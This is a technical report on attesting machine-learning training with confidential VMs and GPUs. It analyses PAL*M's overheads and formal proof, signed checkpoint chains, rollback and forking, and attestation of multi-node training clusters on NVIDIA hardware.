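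Dataset publishers are more likely to provide an ordinary hash than a multiset hash, so PAL\*M can run a separate operation, proof of binding, that computes both from the same data and signs them together. This took 337.5 seconds for one hundredth of BookCorpus, a collection of text from unpublished novels. The full collection would take more than nine hours at the same rate, but the operation only has to run once per dataset.

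### Whether the record fixes the order

The dataset hash does not attest the order of sampling. It is a multiset hash, so two runs on the same records in different orders will have the same hash, even though they will generally end with different weights.

A verifier may be able to work out the order of the training data from other parts of the evidence. The code that shuffles the data is in the trust domain, so a verifier who recognises the software's measurements knows how it chooses an order. If the training configuration includes a fixed random seed for the shuffle, the configuration's hash covers that seed, and a verifier with the code, the configuration and the length of the dataset could compute the order. If the program instead draws a new seed during the run and does not record it, the verifier learns only that the approved code picked some order.

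The paper describes the training configuration as the file that specifies hyperparameters, the settings of the training run. This description does not explicitly include the seed, so a developer who wants a record of the data order should add the seed to the file. The paper's claim that PAL\*M detects reordered data holds when a disk returns the wrong record for an index, but not when the program requests the indexes in a different order.

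### Linking training to the steps around it

A proof of training covers only one step in a model's history. PAL\*M defines similar attestations for preparing a dataset, calculating statistics about it, fine-tuning, evaluation, and quantization, which stores weights at lower precision to save memory. A verifier can connect these attestations by matching hashes. If the output hash in a preparation record matches the dataset hash in a training record, the model was trained on the output of that preparation. A fine-tuning record contains the hash of the starting model, which a verifier can use in the same way to find the original training run.

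The chain breaks if any step is not attested. Chantasantitam and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, on a version of BookCorpus already split into sequences of 1,024 tokens. The training record therefore identifies those sequences and not the original text. PAL\*M could have attested the preparation as well, but to save time they tested that operation on only a hundredth of the collection. They showed that each step works separately, but did not demonstrate a complete chain from the full text of BookCorpus to the finished model.

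### The time PAL\*M adds

The test machine had an Intel Xeon processor and one H100 with 94 GB of memory. The trust domain had 32 virtual processors and 128 GB of memory. Each figure is the average of five runs. The baseline is the same job in the same trust domain without PAL\*M's measurements, so the figures exclude any overhead from TDX and the GPU's confidential mode.

The main experiment trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. With the dataset in memory, PAL\*M added about three seconds to a run of nearly seven hours, or 0.014 percent. With the dataset on disk, it added almost 24 minutes.

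The paper calculates overhead as a share of the total time with PAL\*M, which gives a smaller figure than the more usual increase over the baseline. The last column below shows that increase, calculated from the paper's times. All rows are for datasets on disk.

| Operation | Baseline | With PAL\*M | Overhead in the paper | Increase over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2 | 401.20 min | 425.03 min | 5.61% | 5.94% |
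| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B | 258.07 min | 261.74 min | 1.40% | 1.42% |
| Fine-tuning Gemma-3-4B | 361.82 min | 369.56 min | 2.09% | 2.14% |
| Fine-tuning Phi-4-Mini | 168.16 min | 170.48 min | 2.27% | 1.38% |
| Preparing 1/100 of BookCorpus | 236.12 s | 378.62 s | 37.64% | 60.4% |
| Statistics on BookCorpus | 331.73 min | 576.97 min | 42.50% | 73.9% |

PAL*M reports its highest fine-tuning overhead, 2.27 percent, for Phi-4-Mini, but the times listed beside that figure imply 1.36 percent by the paper's own method. The overhead is small either way. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it is less than the ten-minute difference between the baseline with data in memory and the baseline with data on disk.

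The rows differ so much because adding a record to the multiset hash takes between 2.3 and 2.6 milliseconds, whatever the program does with the record afterwards. Training GPT-2 on one sequence takes 43 milliseconds and fine-tuning Llama on one example takes 311, so the hashing makes little difference. Calculating a statistic takes less than 4 milliseconds per record, so the hashing is a large part of the run. A different multiset hash, based on elliptic curves, cut the measurement time by 47 percent in a test on dataset statistics. The running time of the version tested depends on the input, which could reveal something about private data, so the paper recommends it only for public datasets.

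Producing the signed evidence takes about a second for every operation, because the reports that the processor and GPU sign are short regardless of the model's size. Hashing the model takes longer. With the dataset in memory, all the measurements for fine-tuning Llama took 29 seconds, in a run of almost four and a half hours.

These results are encouraging for larger models, which need more computation per record and so should spend a smaller share of their time on hashing. But the experiments did not test a dataset too large for memory, which is the case that makes the multiset hash necessary. The prepared version of BookCorpus took up 2.74 GB, which fits easily in the trust domain's 128 GB. A dataset of several terabytes could slow the run in ways this test would not reveal, such as a backlog in reading and hashing the data. At 2.44 milliseconds per sequence, one process can measure about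 410 sequences a second, so a system that trained faster would have to divide the hashing among several processes and multiply their results together. The paper suggests combining results from several machines in the same way, but leaves the attestation of distributed training to future work.

### What the formal proof covers

The January 2026 abstract describes PAL\*M as secure but doesn't mention a formal proof. A revised version adds one, using the Tamarin Prover, a program that checks security protocols. The user writes the protocol as a set of rules, specifies which messages an attacker can read or change, and states the security goals. Tamarin then searches for any sequence of events that would violate those goals. It assumes that hashes and signatures work perfectly, so it looks for flaws in how the protocol uses them, not in the cryptography itself.

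Chantasantitam and colleagues modelled four cases, with datasets in memory or on disk and outputs either public or private. Tamarin verified every specified goal, taking less than 90 seconds per case. According to the results, the signing keys stay secret, and an accepted quote can come only from a quoting enclave that first checked the processor's report. The inputs must have been in protected memory, and the output must result from the requested operation on those inputs.

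The last of these results is weaker than it sounds. The model represents training as a single function, `runOp(op, I)`, which always gives the same output for the same operation and inputs. It contains no Python, PyTorch or GPU code, so Tamarin could not detect a bug in the training program or a script that only pretended to train. The model also represents the trust domain's software as a single value, and the proof assumes that this value identifies the kernel and training code in addition to whatever the hardware measures at launch.

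The model also makes it hard for a forged quote to appear. Its published rules let the verifier consider a quote only after the quoting enclave has passed on an internal marker for that quote, which an attacker cannot make. Part of the result about authentic quotes therefore follows from how the rules are set up, and the proof is weaker independent evidence for the security of Intel's signing process than the list of goals suggests.

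For datasets on disk, the proof assumes that two runs with the same multiset read the data in the same sequence. In Tamarin, this assumption is a restriction on the cases considered, not a proven result. The paper supports it with the hand-written proof about indexes and records described above, which does not address order. The assumption is harmless inside the Tamarin model, where the program always reads the records in numerical order. Tamarin uses it to derive that two runs of the same operation with equal multisets produce equal models. For real training with shuffled data, that conclusion is false unless something else, such as a recorded seed, fixes the order.

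The model behind PAL\*M's proof does not cover replacing the GPU. It treats the GPU and the trust domain as one protected unit, on the grounds that they exchange keys before the trust domain launches. This is hard to reconcile with the H100, where the driver negotiates those keys from inside the trust domain and therefore only after launch. PAL\*M may still be safe if its software checks the GPU at the right moment and stops if the GPU has been replaced, but the proof does not show that it does.

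The paper's threat model excludes physical attacks, such as replacing a GPU or attaching a device to the memory bus, as TEE.fail does. It also excludes side channels, which reveal secrets through indirect signs such as timing or power use. The paper acknowledges that side channels can leak keys and refers readers to separate work on defences. Duddu's slides on both systems, *Towards Verifiable ML Properties using Trusted Hardware*, list among their assumptions that attestation keys do not leak. A prover with a leaked attestation key could sign a false training record without running PAL\*M.

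A less exotic risk is that something in the trust domain changes after the hardware has measured it. Chantasantitam (2026) warns in his master's thesis, *Towards Auditable Properties of Machine Learning Systems*, that attestation at launch cannot detect an attacker who later corrupts a model's weights in memory. In a training run, the attacker could alter the weights shortly before PAL\*M hashed them. The hash would match the altered checkpoint, and the quote would wrongly attribute it to the recorded data and settings. He proposes a monitor called EVOLVE, which checks that only the correct part of a program can modify its output. He tested it on TDX with a program that routes requests between classifiers, a far simpler job than training a language model.

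## Signing a series of checkpoints with a key made inside the confidential VM

PAL\*M ends each operation with its own quote. A run that saves checkpoints for weeks could instead use a single quote to certify a signing key, then sign every checkpoint with that key:

1. The program in the confidential VM generates a key pair in protected memory. The private key never leaves the VM.
2. The verifier sends a nonce, and the prover gives the run an identifier.
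3. The program hashes the public key, the run identifier and the nonce together, and supplies the result as report data.
4. The processor's attestation system produces a quote, which the prover publishes with the three values.
5. Each time the program saves a checkpoint, it puts the checkpoint's hash in a short record and signs the record.

SHA-512 outputs exactly 64 bytes, so one hash fills the report data field. The three values should have fixed lengths, because otherwise two different sets of values could concatenate to the same string. The verifier checks the quote and recomputes the hash once. After that, it needs only the public key to check each record.

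Other systems already use the first half of this method. *CVM-Store* (Sommer, Misono and colleagues, 2026) describes a confidential VM that puts the hash of a temporary public key in its evidence, so that an outside party can encrypt secrets that only that VM can read. TEEVISOR, the system in *Enabling Extended SGX Enclaves inside Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026), also uses its key for signing. It hashes a public key, a nonce and a code measurement into one AMD report, and a key service accepts all later reports signed with the matching private key. *GOAT* (2020) describes an early version for training, in which an SGX enclave signs a hash of the final weights, a version number, the dataset's hash and the client's public key.

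### Why use a key when quotes are cheap

Speed is a weak reason to sign checkpoints with a key in the VM instead of fetching a hardware report for each one. *VerifiableFL* (Guo, Vaswani and colleagues, 2024) fetched a signed report from an AMD processor in less than 7 milliseconds, and even the one second PAL\*M needs is negligible if checkpoints are ten minutes apart. *Kettle* (2026), a system that attests software builds, uses no key in the VM. It puts the hash of a build's record in the first 32 bytes of report data and the nonce in the rest. A training program could do the same for every checkpoint.

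The better reason to use this key is that it shows the checkpoints came from the same VM session. A quote identifies the software and the processor, but two quotes with the same measurements could come from two different VMs, or from one VM before and after a restart. If a private key exists only in one VM's memory, everything signed with it comes from one uninterrupted session. The verifier also has only one set of certificates and revocation lists to check, and the program can keep signing even if the host stops passing requests to the quoting enclave.

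In exchange, the evidence now depends on software keeping a key secret for the whole run.

### What VerifiableFL and Phala sign

VerifiableFL is for federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model on their own data and send updates to a central party. It runs each task, such as local training or combining the updates, in a separate confidential VM. After each task it produces a signed record with hashes of the inputs and outputs and a measurement of the code. An auditor connects the records into a graph by matching hashes, as with PAL\*M's attestations. If the hash of the central party's output model differs from that of the model a participant trained on next, someone changed the model in transit. If a participant skipped a required step, such as adding noise for privacy, that step is missing from the graph.

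Guo and colleagues avoid keys held in software in their design, because researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from TEEs through side channels. Instead, AMD's secure processor signs every record. But AMD doesn't allow outsiders to load modified firmware, so the prototype uses a virtual TPM, which runs in the same VM as the training code at a higher privilege level. The processor endorses the virtual TPM's key in a single hardware report at launch. The prototype therefore relies on a key held in software, although the training code can't read it.

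Training GPT-2 on four H100s with VerifiableFL was less than 10 percent slower than in ordinary VMs. Training LeNet, a small image classifier, was 29 percent slower because each round involved so little training that the fixed overhead took up a large share of the time.

Phala, a cloud company, uses a method closer to the one above, but for answers from AI models rather than training. Its gateway, a server that forwards customers' requests to models, runs in a TDX trust domain and publishes a set of public keys. Phala's *Attestation* tells customers to recompute the digest of this key set and confirm that the quote's report data commits to both the digest and their own nonce. The gateway signs a receipt for each answer. According to Phala's *Receipt*, the receipt includes hashes of the request and response, an ordered log of events and the digest of the key set.

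The signing key in Phala's sample receipt is named `dstack-kms-receipt-ed25519-v1`. "KMS" usually stands for key-management service, so a central service may supply the key. That would suit a gateway running on several machines, but a training record would lose continuity if two VMs could hold the same key.

### A run with ten checkpoints

Suppose a run has 10,000 steps and saves a checkpoint every 1,000. Each record contains the step, the checkpoint's hash, the configuration's hash, a measurement of the data used so far, and the hash of the previous record. The program signs all five together. The table shows four of the ten records, with hashes shortened to four characters. The last column is not part of the record, but anyone can compute it.

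| Record | Step | Checkpoint | Configuration | Data so far | Previous record | Hash of this record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4,000 | a41c | 7d02 | 5e90 | 1b6f | c3d8 |
| 5 | 5,000 | 09be | 7d02 | 82a7 | c3d8 | 4f11 |
| 6 | 6,000 | e652 | 7d02 | 3c0d | 4f11 | 98ea |
| 7 | 7,000 | 57f3 | 7d02 | d1b4 | 98ea | 20c5 |

If the prover replaces the file for checkpoint 5, the new file's hash will not be 09be. The prover could edit the record to match, but could not sign the edited version.

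If the prover deletes record 5, record 6 still contains the hash 4f11, but record 4, which now comes before it, hashes to c3d8. If the prover deletes only the checkpoint file, the record remains, so the verifier can tell which file is missing. If the prover swaps the files for checkpoints 5 and 6, neither file's hash matches its record. Swapping the records breaks the links and puts the steps out of order.

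If the prover withholds the last records in the chain, say records 9 and 10, the first eight are still valid. The configuration should therefore state the planned number of steps, so that a verifier who receives only eight records knows that the run either stopped early or continued and the prover withheld the later records.

The chain also needs a fixed beginning. Liu and Sharma, whose fingerprinting system uses a similar chain, start with a root record that includes the nonce, the configuration, the first public key and hashes of the initial weights, optimizer state and update function. For a run on a confidential GPU, the root record should also include the hash of the GPU's attestation report. Record 1 contains the hash of the root record, so the prover cannot attach record 1 to a different run.

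PAL\*M's multiset hash works well for the data column, because the program can copy out the running product at any checkpoint. The verifier can then isolate the data used between two checkpoints by dividing the later product by the earlier one. In the toy example with the prime 101, the product was 58 after two records and 61 after three. Dividing 61 by 58 modulo 101 gives 62, the hash of the third record. To do this on a real run, the verifier must know which records the program read in that interval, so it needs the shuffle's seed as well as the dataset.

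### Crashes and altered files

Suppose the VM crashes at step 6,400. The private key was only in memory, so it is gone. A new VM generates a new key, obtains a new quote and resumes from checkpoint 6.

The first record under the new key should contain the hash of record 6 and the hash of the checkpoint the program has just loaded, to join the two parts. The verifier checks both quotes and confirms that the checkpoint hash is e652, the value in record 6. The final record then covers steps 6,001 to 6,400 once, although the hardware performed them twice.

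The host could alter the checkpoint on disk between the crash and the restart. As PAL\*M does with training data, the program must therefore hash the copy it has loaded into protected memory and resume from that copy. The hash must cover everything the program reloads. If it covered only the weights, the host could change the optimizer state, the position in the dataset or the running data measurement without changing the hash.

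An operator could instead encrypt and save the private key so that a restarted VM could keep using it. But this would hide the restart from the verifier and could let two VMs use the key at once, so a new key is better for a training record.

Liu and Sharma are stricter about restarts. They allow one attempt per nonce and reject any run that aborts, so that a dishonest trainer can't keep retrying until the random checks miss the cheating. That rule is hardly workable for a run that lasts weeks on hardware that sometimes fails. A more practical policy would accept restarts but require a record of each.

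### Two continuations from one checkpoint

After the crash, the host could hide everything after record 4 and give checkpoint 4 to the new VM. Encrypting and authenticating the files would not prevent this, because an old snapshot still passes its authentication check, as Sommer and colleagues point out. The program cannot detect the rollback by itself either. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) explains that a rollback and a server crash are indistinguishable from inside the TEE.

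The prover now has two valid versions of record 5 and can choose which one to present. Starting two VMs from the same checkpoint has the same effect, since each VM makes its own key and gets its own genuine quote.

Both versions are true, because the recorded program did produce each checkpoint from the recorded inputs. In VerifiableFL, Guo and colleagues say explicitly that a record proves only that "at least one execution" gave the stated result. A fork matters when the verifier wants to know the whole history, including attempts the prover abandoned.

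*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) proposes a TEE that repeats randomly chosen training steps to check the work of an untrusted GPU. If the TEE finds a deviation, it stops the run and saves a failure flag so that the same TEE won't certify later results. The proposal requires rollback protection for this, because a host that could restore the TEE's state from before the failure could erase the flag.

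The traditional defence is a monotonic counter, a number that hardware can increase but never decrease. The program saves the current number with its state and rejects any state with an old number. This has several drawbacks for training:

- Confidential VMs have no such counter. Earlier work borrowed SGX's counters, but Sommer and colleagues report that each update took 60 to 250 milliseconds and that the counters wore out within days.
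- A counter normally belongs to one server, so a run could not restart on another machine without help from a trusted party.
- A counter does not stop cloning. *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (2026) concludes that a complete defence needs a trusted third party, which may be a single service or a distributed one.

For checkpoints, the third party just has to store the hash of the latest record for each run and accept a new record only if it contains that hash. It would accept the first version of record 5 and reject the second. The verifier could do this itself, or the prover could submit records to a public log. The counter service in CVM-Store groups updates to keep storage fast, and applications can set its interval between 1 and 281 milliseconds. Checkpoints are so infrequent that a training program could wait for confirmation of each one.

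This guarantees only that there is one registered chain. A prover with a readable copy of checkpoint 6 can continue training it on unattested hardware, and no counter will record this.

### A key that leaks or signs for other software

Anyone who obtains the private key can sign a record for any file. The original quote still passes verification, and the forged record looks exactly like a real one. Registering records with a third party would at least expose a forgery that conflicted with a genuine record.

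Liu and Sharma limit the damage from a stolen key by using each key once. Every record includes the public key for the next record, and the program derives the next private key from a hash of the current one, which it then discards. A thief who steals the key for record 7 can derive the keys for records 8, 9 and 10 but cannot work backwards to forge record 6. Generating each new key from fresh randomness would prevent the thief from deriving later keys, but a thief who stole a key before the program used it could still sign a record that named the thief's own key as the next one.

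The key can be misused without leaking. Suppose a service inside the VM holds the key and signs any hash that another process sends it. A process that had done no training could submit the hash of a file from the internet and receive a valid signature. An administrator who could log in and run the signing tool by hand could do the same.

The recorder, the part of the program that signs, should compute each hash itself from the weights in memory, directly after the training step named in the record, and accept no hashes from outside. It should use its key only to sign these records, because a signature made for another purpose might pass as a training record. Phala's key set, for example, has separate keys for receipts, encryption and network connections.

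### What the quote has to cover

A signature means "this program produced the file" only if the verifier can identify all the code that could use the key, alter the weights or change what the recorder hashes. That includes:

- the virtual firmware, the kernel and the GPU driver
- the code that generates the key, including its source of randomness
- the training program with its Python and GPU libraries
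- the code that loads data, measures it and restores checkpoints
- the recorder
- any other program or setting that gives access to the VM, such as remote login or debugging

Much of this loads after launch, so a verifier who checks only MRTD will miss it. Phala has customers replay the entries in one of TDX's runtime registers and check the measured hash of the file that lists the gateway's containers. Phala adds that passing this check identifies a reviewed release only if the customer compares the hash with an independently obtained list; the gateway's own statement about its source code is not enough.

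Another weakness is that the single quote covers only what the VM had measured when the program requested it. If the VM loads another program an hour later, the runtime register changes, but the existing quote still shows the old value. The image could block any more code from loading once the key exists, or the program could request a second quote at the end whose report data contains the hash of the last record. If the runtime registers had the same values in both quotes, the VM had measured no new code in between. The second quote would add very little overhead, but the comparison would miss code that the VM ran without measuring.

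### The cost of hashing each checkpoint

Signing takes the same few milliseconds for any checkpoint because the program signs only a short record, but hashing time grows with the size of the file. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that GPT2-XL, with 1.6 billion parameters, takes 34 seconds to save as a PyTorch file and up to 26 seconds to hash on a CPU, depending on the algorithm.

The choice of hash algorithm probably explains most of the 26 seconds. GPT2-XL takes up 8.6 GB in their tests, so the hashing speed was about 0.33 GB per second. Sommer and colleagues measured 0.29 GB per second for SHA-3 in a confidential VM, but about 1 GB per second for SHA-256, which many processors have special instructions to speed up. Guo and colleagues hashed 1 GB with SHA-256 in 686 milliseconds. At these SHA-256 speeds, hashing GPT2-XL would take six to nine seconds.

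Sentry reduces the time further by hashing the model on the GPU. An ordinary hash can't use a GPU's thousands of parallel threads because each step depends on the previous one. Sentry divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes the blocks in parallel, then hashes the results in pairs until one value remains. The fastest version reads the weights in place in GPU memory and needs only 54 MB of extra space for GPT2-XL. A version that first copies them into one continuous block needs another 8.6 GB.

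On an RTX A6000, a workstation GPU, the fastest version was between 11 and 269 times as fast as the CPU. The largest speedup, for GPT2-XL with SHA-3, would cut 26 seconds to about a tenth of a second. With SHA-256, the speedup was at most 30 times on that GPU and 52 times on an A100, because the CPU was already faster at SHA-256 than at SHA-3.

Gan and Ghodsi did not test a GPU in confidential mode, so their results need to be applied to attested training with care. Their system also copies the signing key to the GPU and signs there, which would be unwise on an H100, whose memory is unencrypted. A training program could instead keep the key in the VM and have the GPU return only the hash. The hash also differs from the ordinary SHA-256 of the saved file, so the record must specify the hashing method. A verifier without a GPU can compute the hash more slowly on a CPU.

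Sentry can also measure training data on the GPU. It hashes each record and adds the results to a running value, so, as with PAL\*M, the order of the records doesn't matter. With batches of 32, checking the data on the GPU took 13 percent of the loading and preparation time for an image dataset and 5 percent for a text dataset, compared with 41 and 76 percent on the CPU. But the running value is only 64 bytes long, and collisions are much easier to find in a sum of many hashes than in a single hash of the same length. A cryptographer should review that length before anyone relies on it against a dishonest prover.

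Hashing on the GPU doesn't shorten the 34 seconds it takes to save the file. A program could copy the weights to protected CPU memory, then hash and write that copy while the GPU continues training. At 1 GB per second, one CPU core would process a 100 GB checkpoint in less than two minutes, which would delay the run only if checkpoints were closer together than that.

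## Attesting a cluster instead of a single GPU

A large training run might use 1,024 GPUs, with eight in each server. If each server runs one confidential VM, the cluster produces 128 CPU quotes and 1,024 GPU reports. All of them can be valid even if the machines never worked together. A prover could attest 128 servers that were idle or running unrelated jobs, and train the model somewhere else. The verifier also needs a statement that these machines, and no others, ran the job that produced the checkpoint.

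PAL\*M does not provide attestation for a cluster. Chantasantitam and colleagues assume that the model fits in a single GPU's memory. Combining the multiset hashes from several nodes (the servers taking part in a job) would show that the nodes had together read the whole dataset, but not that their work went into the checkpoint. The researchers leave proofs of distributed training to future work, and name corrupted nodes as one of the problems to study. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), a framework for recording a model's history, also lists support for distributed training as future work.

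VerifiableFL covers several machines, but its participants exchange models only once per round, so the hardware can sign a record of each exchange. Nodes in a cluster exchange gradients at every training step. Signing a hardware report for each message would be far too slow, so the nodes have to authenticate their connections instead.

### A design for one attested job

The design below extends the signing-key method from one VM to a cluster. It adds a coordinator, a confidential VM that runs measured code and has its own quote and signing key.

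1. Each node's VM checks its eight GPUs and generates a key pair in protected memory. It then obtains a quote whose report data commits to the public key, the run identifier, the verifier's nonce and the GPU evidence.
2. The coordinator appraises the quotes and writes a membership list, which gives each node's number, public key, quote hash and GPU identifiers. It signs the list and sends it to every node.
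3. The nodes open encrypted connections to one another. Each node accepts a connection only from the holder of a key on the list.
4. At each checkpoint, every node hashes its shard, the part of the weights and optimizer state that it saves. It signs a record containing that hash, the shard's number, the training step and the hash of the membership list.
5. The coordinator checks the signatures, confirms that it has every shard and that all of them come from the same step, and combines the hashes in a Merkle tree.
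6. The coordinator signs the root of the tree together with the step, the configuration's hash, the data measurement, the membership list's hash and the hash of the previous checkpoint record.

Much of this already exists in products or papers, but the parts that join the nodes into one job are the design's own:

| Stage | Existing work | The design's own addition |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Attest nodes | Intel Trust Authority attests a CPU with up to eight GPUs | One run identifier in all the quotes |
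| 2. Admit nodes | Key brokers release secrets only to attested VMs | The signed membership list |
| 3. Protect traffic | Standard encrypted connections, and keys that a quote certifies | Accepting only keys on the list |
| 4. Hash shards | PAL\*M and Sentry hash whole models | A signed record for each shard |
| 5. Build the tree | Sentry hashes blocks of a model in a tree, and Atlas keeps its log of records in one | A tree of checkpoint shards |
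| 6. Sign the root | Atlas signs file hashes with a key generated in a TEE | One signature for a checkpoint from many nodes |

The key broker in NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* resembles the admission stage. It gives a VM a model's decryption key only after the VM passes attestation. A training job could use the same mechanism to give each approved node a secret it needs to join. That would control admission, but the design also needs a signed list so that a verifier can determine months later which nodes joined.

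The verifier should receive all 128 node quotes with the list, so it can repeat the coordinator's appraisal. It should also check that no GPU identifier appears twice, since a prover could otherwise pass off a small cluster as a large one. Each shard record contains the list's hash, so if the coordinator gave different lists to different nodes, their records would contain different hashes.

Encryption alone does not protect the gradients in stage 3, because the host controls the network and could resend a genuine message from an earlier training step. Common protocols such as TLS authenticate and number the messages within a connection, so the receiver can detect a resent message. The measured software must send all training traffic through these connections, because a single unprotected path would let the host change the result.

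### Combining the shards

For four shards with hashes *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, the root of the Merkle tree is:

root = H(H(*a* ‖ *b*) ‖ H(*c* ‖ *d*))

Someone who has only the third shard can compute *c*. With *d* and H(*a* ‖ *b*), they can then recompute the root and compare it with the signed value. For 128 shards, they would need seven extra hashes, or 224 bytes with SHA-256.

The complete list of 128 hashes takes up only 4 KB, so the coordinator could sign a hash of the list instead of using a tree. A tree is more useful if the program hashes each of the model's many thousands of tensors separately. Either way, the record must specify how the program divided the checkpoint, because the same weights split among 64 nodes would give a different root.

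Splitting the checkpoint also makes hashing faster. One CPU core would take more than three and a half hours to hash a 12.8 TB checkpoint with SHA-256, but 128 nodes, each hashing its own shard, would finish in less than two minutes.

Developers often merge the shards before releasing a model, and may drop the optimizer state or lower the precision of the weights. The released files then match none of the hashes in the tree. To connect them to the training run, a measured program has to load the shards, check them against the signed root, write the release files and sign the new hashes. PAL\*M's attestation for quantization could be a template for this conversion.

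### What one unattested node can do

If the prover attests only 127 of the 128 nodes, the one unattested node can still change the whole model.

In data-parallel training, each node has a copy of the model and calculates a gradient from its own part of the data. The nodes average their gradients and use the average to update every copy. Suppose there are four nodes, and their correct gradients for one weight are 2, 3, 4 and 3, which average 3. If the last node sends −29 instead, the average becomes −5. Someone who controls that node can produce any average they want, provided they know or can estimate the sum of the other gradients.

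The honest nodes then update their weights with the false average, hash the result and sign accurate records of it. Their quotes are genuine and their shards match the signed root. But the recorded data and code did not produce the checkpoint, because the false gradient need not have come from any data.

The training program could limit the size of each node's gradient to reduce what a dishonest node can do in one step, but small changes could still add up over thousands of steps. The danger is greater if the model is split across nodes, because each node then holds weights that the others do not have. An unattested node could replace its weights before a checkpoint.

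The coordinator should therefore refuse to sign a checkpoint if any node is missing from the list, even if the other 127 quotes are valid. Forgery is also more rewarding against a cluster, because a prover who can extract the attestation key from one machine can forge that node's quote and use the node to corrupt the run while the other 127 remain honest.

### Replacing a node during the run

In a run that lasts weeks, some hardware is likely to fail. Suppose the program saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps and node 17 fails at step 6,400. The operator starts a new VM on a spare server, with a new key and quote, and the coordinator issues a second membership list. All the nodes then return to the checkpoint at step 6,000.

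Later, node 90 fails at step 8,200, and there is no spare. The job returns to step 8,000 and continues with 127 nodes. The membership record now looks like this, with hashes and keys shortened to four characters:

| List | First step | Nodes | Change | Starting point | Previous list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 128 | None | Initial weights | None |
| 2 | 6,001 | 128 | Node 17: key 3fa1 out, key b80c in | Checkpoint 6,000 | 71e9 |
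| 3 | 8,001 | 127 | Node 90: key 04cd out | Checkpoint 8,000 | c250 |

Each list contains the hash of the list before it and the signed root of the checkpoint the job resumed from. A verifier can work out which machines performed any step in the final history. The other nodes keep their keys and quotes as long as their VMs have not restarted.

Once the old node 17's key is removed, all remaining nodes must close their connections to that node, and the coordinator must reject any record the old node signs for a step after 6,000. Otherwise, the host could report a working node as failed and let it keep sending gradients alongside its replacement.

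List 3 raises a different problem, because 127 nodes cannot divide the work exactly as 128 did. The program could give some nodes more data or use a smaller batch, and these choices may lead to different weights. The configuration should specify in advance which option the program will use.

If only one GPU in a server fails, the simplest policy is to restart the VM and treat the server as a new node. The VM then checks all eight GPUs again. If the coordinator fails, its replacement needs the latest membership list and checkpoint record. The host could supply old versions of both, so the third party that stores the latest checkpoint record should also store the latest membership list.

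### What the hardware protects inside a server

How much of a cluster's traffic the hardware protects depends on the generation of GPU:

| Hardware and mode | GPUs in one protected environment | Traffic between those GPUs | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, single GPU | 1 | Not applicable | Shipping |
| Hopper, Protected PCIe | 8 | Unencrypted | Shipping |
| Blackwell B200 and B300 | Up to 8 | Encrypted by the GPUs | Shipping |
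| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | Encrypted | Chips in production |

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains how the Hopper and Blackwell modes differ. In Hopper's single-GPU mode, a confidential VM can have only one GPU, so the example cluster would need 1,024 VMs, each with its own CPU quote.

Hopper's Protected PCIe mode gives one VM all eight GPUs in a server and the four NVSwitches that connect them. The mode encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs, but not traffic on NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs. NVIDIA says that attestation in this mode measures the configuration of the switches as well as the GPUs. The verifier therefore has to check 512 switches across the 128 servers, in addition to the other evidence. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its confidential container software list the H100 with Protected PCIe as a supported platform.

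Measuring a switch does not protect the traffic on the links connected to it. In *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user asks whether a physical attack could compromise this unencrypted traffic. The reply confirms that it could, but adds that equipment for reading NVLink may be hard to obtain because the technology is proprietary. Falsifying a training record this way would probably be even harder, since the attacker would have to change gradients in transit, not just read them. A verifier still has to consider this attack if the prover owns the servers.

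Blackwell closes this gap by encrypting NVLink. According to a reply in the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, it has dedicated hardware for this. NVIDIA described the feature some time before customers could use it. Nertney and Mandakolathur's white paper covers it in August 2025, but NVIDIA's release notes from the same month (NVIDIA, 2025) list the B200 only in single-GPU mode. A user in the forum thread later confirmed that eight B200s worked with encrypted NVLink on driver version 590.

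Corvex (2026), a cloud company, announced a production deployment on B200 servers in March 2026, with CPU and GPU attestation through Intel Trust Authority. This is the company's own claim, but *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* also used eight B200s with encrypted NVLink to train and serve models.

Nertney and Mandakolathur don't say whether attestation covers the switches in a Blackwell server. If the GPUs encrypt data all the way from sender to receiver, the switches carry only ciphertext and the verifier has less need to measure them. According to the benchmark paper, the switches' multicast function, which sends the same data to several GPUs, does not work in confidential mode. That would be consistent with the switches being unable to read the traffic, but it doesn't prove it.

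### Software protects the traffic between servers

None of the Hopper or Blackwell modes extends beyond one server. NVIDIA says that network connections between applications are outside the trust boundary of its confidential container architecture, and that applications must set up their own secure channels. In the 128-server cluster, protection between servers therefore depends on the software in the VMs, which is why the design needs stage 3.

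Training clusters often use GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read and write GPU memory without going through the CPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* reports that confidential mode blocks this. A gradient has to take a longer route:

1. The sending GPU encrypts the gradient and passes it to its VM.
2. The VM decrypts it, encrypts it again for the network and sends it.
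3. The receiving VM decrypts it and encrypts it for its own GPU.
4. The receiving GPU decrypts it.

Because of the detour, the network cards and the switches between servers handle only ciphertext, so the verifier does not have to attest them. A malicious card could delay or stop the job, but any message it altered would fail the authentication check.

The GPU and the network card could exchange data directly again if both supported TDISP, the standard that underlies the Trusted I/O feature. But a card that reads gradients directly from GPU memory could also alter them, so it would become part of the trusted computing base and need its own attestation. The benchmark paper describes TDISP for both devices as a future direction, because the necessary hardware and driver support was not yet shipping for the system it tested in June 2026.

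### Vera Rubin and the protected rack

Vera Rubin NVL72, the successor to NVIDIA's Blackwell systems, extends protection from a server to a rack. NVIDIA says each rack has 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs, and calls the system's confidential mode the first trusted execution environment at rack scale. Techedt's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports that the system encrypts data across its high-speed connections and provides hardware attestation.

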